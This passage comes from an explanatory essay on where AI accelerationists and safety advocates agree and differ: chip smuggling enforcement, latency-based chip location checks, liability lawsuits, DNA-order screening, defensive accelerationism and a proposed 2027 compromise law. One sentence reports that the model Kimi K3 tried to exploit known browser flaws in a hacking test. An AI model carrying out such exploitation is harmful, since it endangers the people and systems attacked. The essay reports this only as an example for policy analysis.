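The statement shows that people with very different views of AI distrust a company that seeks power and says it does so for everyone's good. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" else. He also said that many safety groups agreed privately but feared losing funding or damaging their relationships, a claim outsiders cannot check. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open-weight models, thinks Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong to sign.

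In his November essay, Amodei argues in partial defence that a leading company can push its rivals to adopt better safety practices, because they compete for the same staff and customers. He concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. Safety-minded signatories mostly reject that trade-off. Verdon does not object to speed, so the defence does not answer his complaint.

### Enforcement against smuggling

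Both of Rhodium Group's scenarios require Washington to stop chip smuggling and unregulated chip rental. Both sides want this, but for different reasons. Amodei wants to protect the American lead, while those who want China to depend on American technology want it to buy licensed chips instead of smuggled ones.

Sacks has supported light enforcement. In June 2025 he argued that AI servers were too big and heavy to smuggle easily, and that officials could simply visit a data centre and count them. Counting alone is not enough if prosecutors are right that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors.

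Support for stopping smuggling weakens when enforcement threatens sales. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and then delayed blacklisting the company for months. If those reports are accurate, an administration that opposed smuggling in principle hesitated when the suspect was one of Nvidia's best customers. The two sides also disagree about which loopholes to close completely. Safety advocates who favour controls want to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power, while those who want China to depend on American technology would allow such rentals under American supervision.

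### Chip location checks

A location check uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200,000 km per second.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay an answer but not speed it up, so the chip can seem further away than it is but never closer. A replica server would fail the test because it lacks the secret key.

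A location check can make an honest customer look suspicious if their network is slow. A smuggler can disconnect a chip, although its failure to respond would itself be a warning. The check also cannot reveal that a Chinese company is renting the chip remotely.

Both sides have shown support for monitoring advanced AI chips. The strategy that Sacks co-signed in July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of hostile countries. Nvidia has developed optional software that could help customers locate their chips, but it opposes compulsory tracking of the kind in the Chip Security Act. On the safety side, Soares's institute has proposed an international agreement under which inspectors would monitor all large groups of AI chips.

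This proposal also shows where the overlap ends. Sacks wants to know whether a chip has reached China, but Soares wants inspectors to know what chips are doing everywhere, including in the United States. Once chips can report their location, it is easier to ask that they also report how much training they do. Accelerationists who support location checks against smuggling therefore have a reason to insist on a narrow law, while safety advocates have a reason to want more covered.

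### Product liability

Sacks and Amodei can agree that people harmed by AI should be able to sue its developer, although Sacks thinks this liability makes an approval process unnecessary and Amodei wants both. Their agreement would be useful if Congress tried to protect developers from lawsuits.

Other accelerationists have been less willing to rely on the courts. Leicht describes a campaign in Illinois where support for rules on how companies deploy AI was "code for liability shields". Amodei opposes such shields, so on this question he is closer to Sacks than some of Sacks's allies are.

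A new group of lawsuits goes further than anything Sacks has proposed. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, the Claims Journal reported. They are using California's law against unfair business practices, rather than product liability, to ask a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Sacks wants companies to pay after they cause harm, whereas blocking development before a catastrophe would give the court some of the power that he refuses to give a regulator.

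### Defences against cyber and biological attacks

The two sides come closest to full agreement on defence against attackers who use AI, because neither wants terrorists or hackers to succeed and the benefit does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence. Sacks and Amodei both take AI-driven cyberattacks seriously, and the accord's first layer covers cyber and biological risks. The 2025 strategy recommended that institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers.

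Unlike controls on models, screening lets a supplier refuse a dangerous order whether the buyer used Claude, a Chinese open-weight model or no AI at all. The supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who is buying. Software updates offer similar protection. Updating a browser, for instance, would presumably remove the known flaws that Kimi K3 tried to exploit in its hacking test.

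Defences also have limits, because a new pathogen may not resemble anything on a screening list, and hospitals and water companies are often slow to update their software. Safety advocates therefore want developers to withhold the most dangerous models until defenders have caught up, and Amodei would give the government power to make them do so. Accelerationists such as Sacks do not support this, because an open-weight model cannot meet a rule that requires its developer to control every copy.

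### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to turn this common ground into a philosophy. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software and protection against pandemics, and preferring those that do not put one group in charge. He recommended it to e/acc supporters as a more selective version of their own view, and to effective altruists as a version of their idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters.

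The emphasis on spreading power should appeal to Verdon and Sacks, who both fear that a few institutions will control AI. The emphasis on defence suits safety advocates. But many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI system that finds flaws in software could let the software's owner fix them or a criminal exploit them, depending on who uses it first. Two people who call themselves defensive accelerationists could therefore share the label but disagree about whether to publish such a system.

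Buterin would go much further than most accelerationists if the danger grew. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he preferred to start with liability but suggested that, if that proved too weak, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need permission each week from several international bodies, which could approve all the chips or none, so that no country could exempt its own. Huang and Sacks are very unlikely to accept this plan. Soares objects that it is too lenient, since he would not let companies approach superintelligence and hope that defences kept up.

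### Leicht's argument for compromise

Leicht thinks accelerationists should support some regulation out of self-interest. In spring 2026, he estimated that widely available models trail the frontier by about nine months, so abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos would reach many more people before the 2028 presidential election. Some of them would probably use these abilities to cause visible harm, which voters would notice more easily than AI's benefits. Populists in both parties would campaign against AI, and moderates would have no record of dealing with its risks. Frightened politicians would then adopt rules that accelerationists had not helped shape.

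He recommends passing a law in 2027 that moderates could defend on television, with at least some help for workers and oversight by outsiders. Accelerationists would support it to prevent a backlash, and safety advocates would support it to prevent a catastrophe. He also wants accelerationist donors to support moderate candidates instead of attacking people like Bores.

*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, an online post written as a joke, illustrates the same argument with nuclear power, which stagnated after Chernobyl and other accidents although it is statistically safer than fossil fuels. One commenter recognized the joke but still agreed that e/acc would do better to accept a slowdown now in exchange for more powerful AI later.

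The midterms gave Leicht's forecast some support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation", though the center has an interest in seeing them that way. But if voters were mainly angry about data centres and jobs, a law on frontier safety might not have calmed them. Leicht partly addresses this objection by proposing to help workers.

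The best reply to Leicht is that a delay may be all some accelerationists need. Suppose a moderate law passed in 2027 would slow progress by 10% a year and prevent anything harsher. If accelerationists block it, they lose nothing for two years but then face a 50% chance of a law that slows progress by 40%, an expected loss of 20% a year. Measured in percentage points of a year's progress, the expected losses over T years are

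moderate law: 10 × T; blocking it: 20 × (T − 2), for T of at least 2.

The two options are equal after four years. Blocking the law is better for someone who cares only about the next three years and worse for someone who cares about the next ten. These numbers are invented. Sacks also expects a moderate law to lead to a harsher one rather than prevent it.

Still, the example suggests that accelerationists such as Huang, who expect AI to develop as other technologies have, should find Leicht persuasive. Huang will have to sell chips under whatever rules follow the backlash. Accelerationists who expect AI to transform the world by 2028 can hope that the transformation comes before the backlash.
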